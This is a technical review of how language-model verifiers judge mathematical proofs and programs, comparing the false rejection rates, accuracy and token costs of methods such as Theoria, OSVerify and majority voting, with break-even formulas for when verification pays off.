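Asking a model to check completeness doesn't always make it too strict. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* describes a filter that uses gpt-oss-120b to check a solution's final answer and then whether each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The researchers compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4, inspected the 17 disagreements by hand and found that the filter was wrong in 13.

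Ten of the 13 errors were false acceptances. In each, the solution omitted an important step, though its approach was usually plausible. The other three were false rejections. Two of those solutions used the same pattern of reasoning several times, and the filter rejected them because they didn't spell out the analogy. The third addressed a badly reworded geometry problem. The solution's author noticed the mistake and recovered the intended problem, but this required an extra assumption, which the filter did not accept.

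The comparison can't reveal errors that both models made, so the filter's true accuracy may be somewhat lower than the reported 93.5%. The direction of its errors is consistent with gpt-oss-120b's results in AdvancedMathBench, where that model accepted 95% of the sound proofs and caught only 39% of the flawed ones. But leniency can depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the model, since gpt-oss-120b rejected 37% of sound proofs under one of Naik and colleagues' strict prompts.

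GPT-5.4 was also sometimes too strict. In a separate check of whether solutions used a requested technique, this caused five of the two models' 14 disagreements, for instance when a solution used the technique without naming it.

### Does asking for reasons make a judge stricter?

Expansion makes a verifier write more before it can accept a step. If writing more makes a model more likely to reject any step, sound or not, the verifier will catch some of the extra flaws only by rejecting more sound proofs too.

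Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested something similar with computer programs. They took more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models then judged, without running the programs, whether each one met its written requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no verdict, and a second also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

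Here are the results for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. The d′ values (discrimination) are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | d′, verdict only | d′, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
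| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs with the longest prompt, so that d′ uses a standard correction for extreme rates.)

Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections for all five models on all three benchmarks. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects, and it made Mistral more lenient on every benchmark. The models did not generally get better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, and with this many programs, most of the changes in d′ could be chance. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, GPT-4o started with only 19 false acceptances, and the longest prompt raised its false rejections from 184 to 451.

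The effect was less consistent for Gemini and Claude than for GPT-4o and Llama. When Jin and Chen reran the longest prompt for a later experiment, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, about the same as with the shortest prompt. Claude rejected 46.0%, ten points more than before. GPT-4o and Llama, which had the largest increases, gave similar results both times.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections and found that the code judges had mostly invented faults rather than quibbled about style. In 48% of the explanations, the judges made a broad claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that the task didn't contain. In this respect, the code judges resemble Qwen3-30B-A3B more than GPT-5.5.

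All three prompts, though, differed from expansion by asking for the verdict first, so the explanation couldn't inform it. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then wrote an explanation that read like an approval. The longest prompt also required reasons only for a rejection, whereas Sun's procedure requires a derivation before the model can accept. Jin and Chen measured how models behave when they expect to have to find and repair a fault. Their results are a good reason to be careful with prompts that ask for a list of flaws, but much weaker evidence about a verifier that has to derive the step first.

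### More text to object to

A judge can also become stricter because the author has written more. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment, false rejections across all five models rose from 39% when the recommender gave no account of its checking to 60% when it gave the most elaborate account. The judges' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones hardly changed, with a d′ of 2.4 at one end and 2.7 at the other.

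About 60% of the stated reasons for these rejections were that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When the experimenters labelled each review with its restaurant, that complaint disappeared and false rejections fell. But three of the five models still became stricter as the account grew longer, while the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, barely changed. About half of the three stricter models' remaining objections treated "not proven" as "wrong", which Sun tries to prevent by separating open steps from flawed ones.

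A judge's stated confidence may not help identify wrong rejections. The most susceptible model's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for models that vet an agent's planned actions. When these models had to review more actions at once, they caught more errors but also rejected more clean plans.

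It's unclear how much of this applies to proofs. A program is correct if it does what the task requires, regardless of the reasoning behind it, but a proof can reach a true conclusion and still be inadequate, so a judge that demands more justification is sometimes right. Chen and colleagues' judges were also reading claims about checking, which anyone could have made up, rather than mathematics.

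The risk of rejecting sound reasoning seems most relevant to a system like Theoria, whose formalizer turned Euclid's short paragraph on primes into 16 transitions, each of which a judge can object to. Sun's experiment is the closest evidence on the effect of expansion itself. The full procedure accepted about as many sound proofs as a single plain prompt, and one fewer than the separate-sentence version. With only 11 sound proofs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

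### Overruling petty objections

Theoria reviews each rejection to avoid rejecting sound reasoning. Its judges must list every objection as a separate numbered point, and a "pedantry filter" then classifies each one as either substantive or a cosmetic complaint about compressed wording. The filter overrules the rejection only if every objection is cosmetic, so a proof with a substantive objection stays rejected even if the other objections are cosmetic.

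The same rule makes the filter less effective when a judge raises many objections. If the filter has an independent 90% chance of recognising each cosmetic objection, it will overrule 90% of rejections with one such objection but only 59% of those with five.

The filter also does little about invented errors, such as a false claim that a proof divides by zero, because these objections aren't cosmetic. It can also dismiss a real gap. In the earlier number theory example, the condition that p does not divide a looks like a detail that mathematicians would leave out, but the claim is false without it.

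The convention lift handles legitimate objections that a standard assumption would resolve. It can add one assumption to the argument if practitioners would make it by default, a published source states it, and adding it fully answers the objection. Theoria records the assumption with the accepted solution. For Sun's two matrix proofs, it could have added that the diagonal entries are positive if it had found a source that says so.

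The proof may now establish something weaker than the problem requires. If the problem was meant to include matrices with zeros on the diagonal, the lift would turn a correct rejection into a false acceptance. A reader can at least see from the record what changed.

### Checking each objection separately

Nie and colleagues' grading rule allows a gap if a competent reader could fill it or the proof doesn't depend on it. This rule should accept the stability argument but still reject a proof that skips its main lemma.

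The rule fails when the model misjudges what is standard. "We may assume that x ≤ y" is routine if swapping x and y leaves the problem unchanged. In a problem about x² + y, the same line can omit half the cases, and a model that has seen it in thousands of correct proofs may accept it without checking.

Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, applies a similar distinction to each objection. It makes successive calls to look for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller parts of it. A "validator" then examines each proposed error separately, using the full proof as context, and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. DeepSeek's meta-verifier and Sun's confirmation prompt also check objections, but OSVerify repeats the check many times and uses the votes to control how often it rejects sound proofs.

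The validator normally judges each proposed error 16 times. If p(e) is the share of those judgments that call the error e substantial, the proof's score is

s = max p(e), taken over all the proposed errors,

and OSVerify rejects the proof if s reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a proof attracts three objections, which get 2, 5 and 14 votes. Its score is 14/16, or 0.875. A proof with many weak objections can still pass, which wouldn't happen if a single complaint were enough.

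Nie and colleagues compared this with voting on the whole proof, using gpt-oss-120b for both. They set the threshold for each method so that it rejected no more than 5% of the valid solutions, then measured how many invalid ones it caught:

| Benchmark | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
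| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Because the limit on false rejections is the same in every column, the improvement over voting can't come from greater strictness. Rejecting a proof whenever any of 16 whole-proof judgments was negative exceeded even a 10% limit on false rejections on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. Assessing a specific objection seems to be easier for a model than assessing a whole proof.

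The exact figures are probably optimistic, since the team chose the thresholds using the same proofs it reported results on. On Putnam100, a validator could also do well partly by recognising who wrote the proof, because the valid solutions are official ones and the invalid solutions come from frontier models. Training produced its largest gain on this benchmark, and the training data included other Putnam solutions. Training didn't help on Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the solutions.

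Mislabeled training solutions could also teach the validator to dismiss real errors. When a solution is labeled valid, the validator is trained to dismiss every error that OSVerify proposes in it. Some of these solutions come from IMO-GradingBench, where Huang and colleagues found real errors in proofs with full marks, and some of those flawed proofs may have remained in the training set.

An accept-or-reject verdict may also be the wrong output to ask for. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, and human experts confirmed mistakes in all of them, but the main conclusions still held after corrections. Rejecting such a paper would not be simply right or wrong, and a list of the mistakes would be more useful to its authors.

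Training a verifier on more sound proofs can also make it reject fewer of them, and this produced the largest improvement in Kong and colleagues' experiments. They then ran the trained verifier eight times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run raised an objection. This raised the share of flawed proofs caught from 77% to 85%, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. Rejecting on a single objection therefore need not cause many more false rejections, although this test had only 94 proofs. The team kept only repaired proofs that stronger models approved, so the verifier probably also learned those models' standards for a sound proof, including the kinds of error they miss.

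### Testing the proposed fix

Jin and Chen make use of the corrected program that a judge supplies when it rejects code. Their filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Overturns the rejection |
| Passes | Fails | Overturns the rejection |
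| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice |

The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The false acceptance rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model.

These results overstate how well the filter works, because a benchmark's own tests are close to an answer key. Someone with a thorough set of tests could run them on the original program and wouldn't need a judge. Without such tests, the filter depends on model-written ones, which can miss a bug or check for something the task doesn't require.

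Some of a verifier's objections can be tested, even though the proof itself can't be run. If the objection is that a formula is false, the verifier can look for a numerical counterexample. If the objection is that a step has a gap, the verifier can write the missing lines, and a second reader can check whether they amount to a routine remark or a new lemma. Naik and colleagues' Proof Repair prompt works roughly like this, except that it rejects a proof whenever the repair needs specific changes, which could make it too strict when those changes are small.

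A successful repair also proves less than a passed test does. If a student cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, a verifier could object, fix the step by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and get the same answer. By the logic of the code filter, the fix was unnecessary and the objection should be discarded. But the objection was right, because cancelling matching digits doesn't work in general.

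## What does expansion cost, and when is it worth paying?

Expansion takes extra computation, because the verifier has to write out or rewrite every step and then check the result. The verifier also withholds correct answers that it couldn't justify. Whether either drawback is acceptable depends on the alternative, which might be to accept every answer, ask one judge for an opinion, or have the solver try again.

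### The computing bill

Gupta and colleagues give the most detailed token count for a system that rewrites every step. When they ran Theoria with small open models, it generated an average of 44,761 output tokens per problem. A single attempt at a solution took 5,284, so verification used about as many output tokens as eight and a half attempts.

The gap in input is much wider, at 71,628 tokens per problem against 795 for one attempt. Each of Theoria's judges receives the problem and the whole trace, so judges read a trace with 16 transitions at least 16 times. If input and output tokens count equally, one verified problem uses as many tokens as 19 attempts. But input tokens are usually cheaper. At the GPT-5-mini prices that Huang and colleagues use, an input token costs an eighth as much as an output token, so one verified problem costs about as much as ten attempts.

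DeepSeekMath-V2 needed far more for the hardest contest problems. Shao and colleagues had it start with 64 proofs of each problem and write 64 analyses of each proof, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any refinement. In each round of refinement, the system pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferably ones that report a defect, and writes a new proof from each pair. This produces 512 new proofs per round for up to 16 rounds, although the search stops as soon as a proof passes all 64 checks. If every new proof also gets 64 analyses, a problem that runs all 16 rounds needs over half a million analyses. These analyses only have to discuss the key or doubtful steps, so expanding every step would take even more computation.

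In Huang and colleagues' test on the 2025 IMO, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points without verification and 22 with progressive verification. The first run used the equivalent of 129,000 output tokens and the second 985,000. That is about 10,000 tokens per point for the first 13 points and about 95,000 per point for the next nine, although these rates are very rough because they come from single runs.

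An and colleagues report that their QED system solved five open research projects, at costs ranging from about $50 to $1,000 per project. These costs include the literature search and proof writing as well as the checking, but exclude the 13 projects that QED didn't solve.

### Correct answers withheld

Coverage is the share of attempted problems whose answer the verifier accepts, and certified precision is the share of accepted answers that match the answer key. A verifier can raise its certified precision by accepting answers only to the easiest problems, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

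Gupta and colleagues measured both on 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, all 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, and 100 problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The "strong" configuration combined Qwen3-14B with gpt-oss-20b as the formalizer. Each of the other configurations used a single model throughout, and the "budget" configuration used Qwen3-14B.

| Benchmark | Configuration | Solver's first answer correct | Coverage | Certified precision |
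|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Strong | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| GPQA | Budget | 60.5% | 30.5% | 75.4% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-32B | 58.7% | 45.3% | 72.8% |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 44.3% | 8.0% | 75.0% |
| AIME | Strong | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| AIME | Budget | 51.1% | 26.7% | 79.2% |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 45.6% | 31.1% | 71.4% |
| MATH-500 | Strong | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | Budget | 95.3% | 74.0% | 95.5% |
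| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% | 98.2% |

On GPQA and AIME, the accepted answers were much more reliable than the solver's answers overall, but there were few of them. The 94.7% precision on AIME comes from just 19 acceptances in 90 attempts, with a 95% interval of 78% to 100%. On MATH-500, the solver was already nearly always right, so withholding a quarter of the answers gained the budget configuration only 0.2 percentage points.

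### Refusals that no judge made

With these models, most refusals came before a judge saw the solution. Gupta and colleagues traced 100 problems in a separate diagnostic run with Qwen3-14B. Twelve runs crashed or stalled. Of the 88 that finished, 52 never reached a judge because the formalizer didn't produce a valid trace. In another 15, the formalizer rejected the solution before any judging. Those 15 rejections might reflect real flaws, but the 52 failures don't show whether the mathematics was sound.

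The most common fault was trivial. The first entry of each state should hold the answer, but in 117 of 277 responses the formalizer put a fact's label there.

The main experiments had a similar problem. In the strong configuration on AIME, 69 of the 90 attempts ended in execution errors, nearly all of them stalls. Only two attempts ended in a recorded refusal. On GPQA, 112 of 300 attempts ended in errors. So the low coverage in the table mostly measures how well small models can keep to a complicated format.

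Some of this lost coverage is avoidable. Replacing only the formalizer, Qwen3-14B, with gpt-oss-20b under the same retry limits raised coverage on GPQA from 14.5% to 30.0% and precision from 81% to 90%. This is probably because gpt-oss-20b handles the format better, but the researchers didn't trace the construction failures in both versions to confirm it.

### Spending the same tokens on voting

The solver could attempt a problem several times with the tokens that Theoria uses on it, and accept an answer only when the attempts agree. This method, called self-consistency, doesn't check any steps. Gupta and colleagues tried it on GPQA, where the answers are option letters and easy to compare.

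Eight attempts use roughly as many output tokens as Theoria. When all eight had to give the same letter, voting accepted 35 of the 100 questions and got 29 right, a precision of 82.9%. Theoria's coverage was also 35%, with a precision of 87.6%. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is better, or that they are equally good.

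The result also depends on how one counts the budget. Nineteen attempts match Theoria's combined input and output tokens. When every attempt that returned an answer had to agree, 19 attempts gave 47 accepted answers, 40 of them right (85.1%). Per 100 questions, voting gave about nine more right answers than Theoria and three more wrong ones. With 30 attempts, at 1.57 times Theoria's total tokens, voting accepted 41 answers, 38 of them right, giving more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Theoria.

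Voting only works on short answers that a program can match, so it can be used to pick an answer to a multiple-choice question but can't be used to check whether a proof of a given theorem is sound. For proofs, the alternative that takes less work than expansion is to have a judge read the whole argument.

### Against a judge who reads the whole answer

Saldivar and Slivinski made that comparison in *Theoria*, using much stronger models on 185 questions from a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The solver could search the web and got 155 right. Theoria accepted 105 answers, of which 96 were right. The solver had answered 58 of the 80 questions Theoria declined correctly.

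They then asked Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 to score each answer as a whole from 0 to 1, and kept the 105 answers each model scored highest to match Theoria's coverage. In a fairer test, they told Opus to accept an answer only when highly confident and otherwise to abstain.

| Method | Accepted (of 185) | Right | Wrong | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 185 | 155 | 30 | 83.8% |
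| Opus, free to abstain | 148 | 134 | 14 | 90.5% |
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 9 | 91.4% |
| Opus, top 105 scores | 105 | 97 | 8 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5, top 105 scores | 105 | 98 | 7 | 93.3% |
| Any two of Theoria and the two top-105 lists | 109 | 102 | 7 | 93.6% |
| Theoria and Opus's top 105 both accept | 77 | 74 | 3 | 96.1% |
| All three accept | 67 | 65 | 2 | 97.0% |

At equal coverage, Theoria was no more precise than a judge that gave one overall score, and the small differences in the judges' favour could easily be due to chance. Saldivar and Slivinski report this openly, and it is a disappointing result for such an elaborate procedure. The abstaining judge had about the same precision as Theoria and accepted 43 more answers.

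They also report a "favourable" count that treats all 105 accepted answers as right, because graders thought the nine mismatches were defensible. That count isn't much use for comparing methods, since nobody re-examined the judges' mistakes in the same way. It is also hard to reconcile with the verdicts of their own four-model panel, which sided with the answer key on one of the nine, with Theoria on two, and with neither on six.

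Theoria looks useful as a second opinion because its errors overlap so little with the judges'. Only two questions caused an error for Theoria and both top-105 lists. Accepting an answer when any two of the three accept it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Theoria alone, but the user has to pay for all three methods.

On 65 questions from GPQA Diamond, with the same strong models, the solver got 59 right. Theoria accepted 34 answers, 33 of them right, and declined 26 correct ones. It accepted all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to multi-step synthesis arguments being hard to rewrite as state changes. If they are right, Theoria declines a much smaller share of correct answers in subjects that suit the format than it does on average.

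### A break-even rule

Whether to withhold 58 correct answers in order to avoid about 20 wrong ones depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let V be the value of a correct accepted answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Suppose that a declined answer is worth nothing and that tokens are free. If the solver gives R right answers and W wrong ones, accepting everything is worth

RV − WL.

A verifier that accepts R′ right answers and W′ wrong ones is worth R′V − W′L. It is the better choice when

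L/V > (R − R′) / (W − W′),

or, in words, when the loss from a wrong answer, relative to the value of a right one, exceeds the number of right answers withheld for each wrong answer avoided.

For Theoria on HLE, this gives (155 − 96) / (30 − 9) = 59/21, or about 2.8. The solver's own answer was right on 97 of the questions that Theoria accepted, but only 96 of the accepted answers matched the key, so the numerator is 59 rather than 58. Someone who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should therefore prefer Theoria to accepting everything.

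But they should prefer the abstaining judge to both. Compared with that judge, Theoria withheld 38 more right answers and avoided only five more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only when L/V is above 38/5, or 7.6. Once L/V exceeds 96/9, or about 10.7, Theoria's accepted answers do more harm than good, and the best policy is to accept none of them. Theoria alone is therefore the best of these options only when L/V is between 7.6 and 10.7.

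That range is imprecise because it depends on a difference of five errors. The lower limit would fall to 6.2 if a regrade changed one of Theoria's nine wrong answers to right, or rise to 9.8 if it changed a right answer to wrong.

The same calculation for the other benchmarks, with counts worked out from the published percentages where necessary, gives very different results:

| Test of Theoria | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even L/V |
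|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, frontier models | 59 | 21 | 2.8 |
| GPQA, frontier models | 26 | 5 | 5.2 |
| GPQA, strong open configuration | 77 | 118 | 0.65 |
| AIME, strong open configuration | 26 | 45 | 0.58 |
| MATH-500, strong open configuration | 34 | 6 | 5.7 |

A break-even of 0.65 means that verification is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. On MATH-500, a wrong answer has to do nearly six times as much harm as a right one does good. The difference comes from how often the solver was wrong, not from the subject matter, since GPQA appears at both ends. The open model missed 44% of its GPQA questions, and the frontier model missed 9% of a smaller set. The verifier therefore had far fewer errors to remove from the frontier model's answers, but it still declined many correct ones. As solvers improve, a verifier that declines correct answers at a fixed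 rate becomes harder to justify.

The low break-even for GPQA also makes Theoria look better than it should, because a user who can run Theoria can also run a vote. Choosing the most common option from eight attempts answered 99 of the 100 questions and got 63 right. Compared with that vote, Theoria's break-even rises from 0.65 to about 1.0. Compared with the stricter 19-attempt vote, which accepted 47 answers, it is about 3.5.

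Two of the simplifying assumptions are easy to relax. If verification costs t per problem and there are N problems, the verifier is worth using when

(W − W′)L > (R − R′)V + Nt.

Someone may take over a declined question, so assuming that a declined answer is worth nothing is often more misleading than assuming that tokens are free. Suppose an expert answers each of the 80 declined HLE questions correctly, at a cost of h per question. The user then has 176 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and does better than by accepting everything if 80h < 21(V + L). If L equals V, the expert's time on each question can cost up to about half of what a right answer is worth.

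In all these figures, an answer is right if it matches the key. A user who needs the argument to be sound should expect worse results, because the outside auditors approved only 61% to 68% of the reasoning that Theoria accepted in the strong GPQA runs. But that user might value a trace that exposes hidden premises, which Theoria's judges caught far more often than a holistic judge did in the planted-error test. V and L don't include the soundness of the argument or the value of the trace, and nobody has measured how much time a trace saves a human reader.

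### Cheap checks first

A verifier can save money by expanding only the proofs that survive a cheaper check. If the cheap check costs c₁, full verification costs c₂, and the cheap check rejects a share s of the proofs, the average cost is

c₁ + (1 − s)c₂,

which is less than c₂ whenever s is larger than c₁/c₂. Progressive verification works on this principle, and so does QED, which checks a proof step by step only if its structure and citations pass first. In a standalone version for people who already have a proof, another model first judges how hard the problem is, and an easy one gets a single quick pass.

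The HLE results suggest how well a cheap first stage might work for Theoria. The abstaining judge accepted 52 answers that Theoria declined, 10 of them wrong. By subtraction, both accepted 96 answers, 4 of them wrong. Running Theoria only on answers the judge accepts would therefore have given 92 right answers and 4 wrong ones, compared with 96 and 9 for Theoria alone. It would also have avoided a fifth of the Theoria runs, which would save money overall if a judge run cost less than a fifth as much as a Theoria run. Compared with the judge alone, the combination withholds 42 right answers and avoids 10 wrong ones, so it breaks even when accepting a wrong answer is 4.2 times as bad as withholding a right one. The break-even for Theoria alone is 7.6.

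The quick check also adds false rejections of its own, which no later stage will correct. This matters most when sound proofs are rare and valuable. In the runs that used GPT-5.5, QED's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. That spared the experts a lot of reading. But 17 is a small sample, so the true share of flawed proofs among the proofs it accepts could plausibly be as high as 16%, and no one knows how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

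For research proofs, expert time is probably a bigger expense than tokens. Nie and colleagues give a formula for it. If a share p of the candidates is valid, and the verifier accepts a share a of the valid ones and rejects a share r of the invalid ones, then the number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one that gets through is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (pa).

If 5% of proofs are valid (p = 0.05) and the verifier accepts 95% of those (a = 0.95), an expert using voting, which rejects 35.9% of invalid proofs on research problems, would read an average of about 13.8 accepted proofs to find a valid one. OSVerify rejects 58.0% of invalid proofs, which reduces the average to 9.4.

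OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, about half of them to validate the proposed errors. Retaining one valid proof takes about 21 candidates, which at that rate would use about four million tokens. Research proofs are longer and would take more, but on an open model that is still a small cost to save an expert from checking four or five of them.

How a verifier uses its tokens matters at least as much as how many it uses. On Putnam problems, with about 128,000 tokens per solution and at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, repeated voting caught 41.4% of the invalid solutions and OSVerify caught 86.2%. Extra votes soon stop helping, so giving repeated voting more tokens wouldn't have closed the gap.

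### Expanding only some of the steps

The other way to reduce the work is to expand fewer steps. An and colleagues noticed that language models tend to spell out the routine parts of a proof and write "clearly" at the hard part. QED therefore requires the prover to mark each step that is original and non-trivial, and to give every bound and case in it. The verifier then checks the marked steps for vague language and looks for difficult steps that the prover left unmarked. When the researchers removed this requirement on two probability problems, the prover worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the harder upper bound.

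This makes the author do most of the expanding, which leaves the verifier little work and is sensible when the author is a model that can try again. It doesn't help with a finished paper by someone else. In that case the verifier has to choose which steps to expand, and it could pick the ones it rates as doubtful or the ones on which the conclusion depends.

Doubt is a poor guide to hidden premises, because a model that fills a gap without noticing won't doubt the step and so won't expand it. Suppose a verifier doubts the steps containing 60% of the gaps in a set of proofs, and expansion exposes 90% of the gaps it is applied to. Expanding only the doubtful steps would then catch 54% of the gaps, while expanding every step would catch 90%.

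It is safer to choose which steps to expand by whether the conclusion depends on them. If the conclusion doesn't depend on a remark, a gap in the remark can't invalidate the theorem, so the verifier can skip it even if it looks suspicious. The saving may be small in a tightly written proof, where nearly every line is needed. A verifier can also misjudge what depends on what, especially when the dependence runs through an unstated premise.

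Sun's agent works through a proof's steps in order of importance and stops once it confirms a flaw, so it can reject a flawed proof with little work. It doesn't skip the less important steps, so a sound proof always takes the full amount of work. The agent wastes the most work on proofs it can neither verify nor refute, because it makes repeated attempts before stopping.

Sun acknowledges that the three-part record for each step makes the agent write more, and suggests that a looser record might do as well. His full procedure tied with the separate-sentence version, which kept no such record, and this is consistent with his suggestion.

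Zhang and colleagues point out that, with a fixed budget, dividing a review into many local checks leaves less effort for each one, and that a true claim passes only if all of them go well. If a single reading of a whole proof goes well 80% of the time, each of 20 local checks has to go well 98.9% of the time to match it. Dividing the work therefore helps only if a step is so much easier to check than the whole proof that a fraction of the effort is enough. That is plausible for a routine line of algebra, but much less so for the step that contains the proof's main idea.
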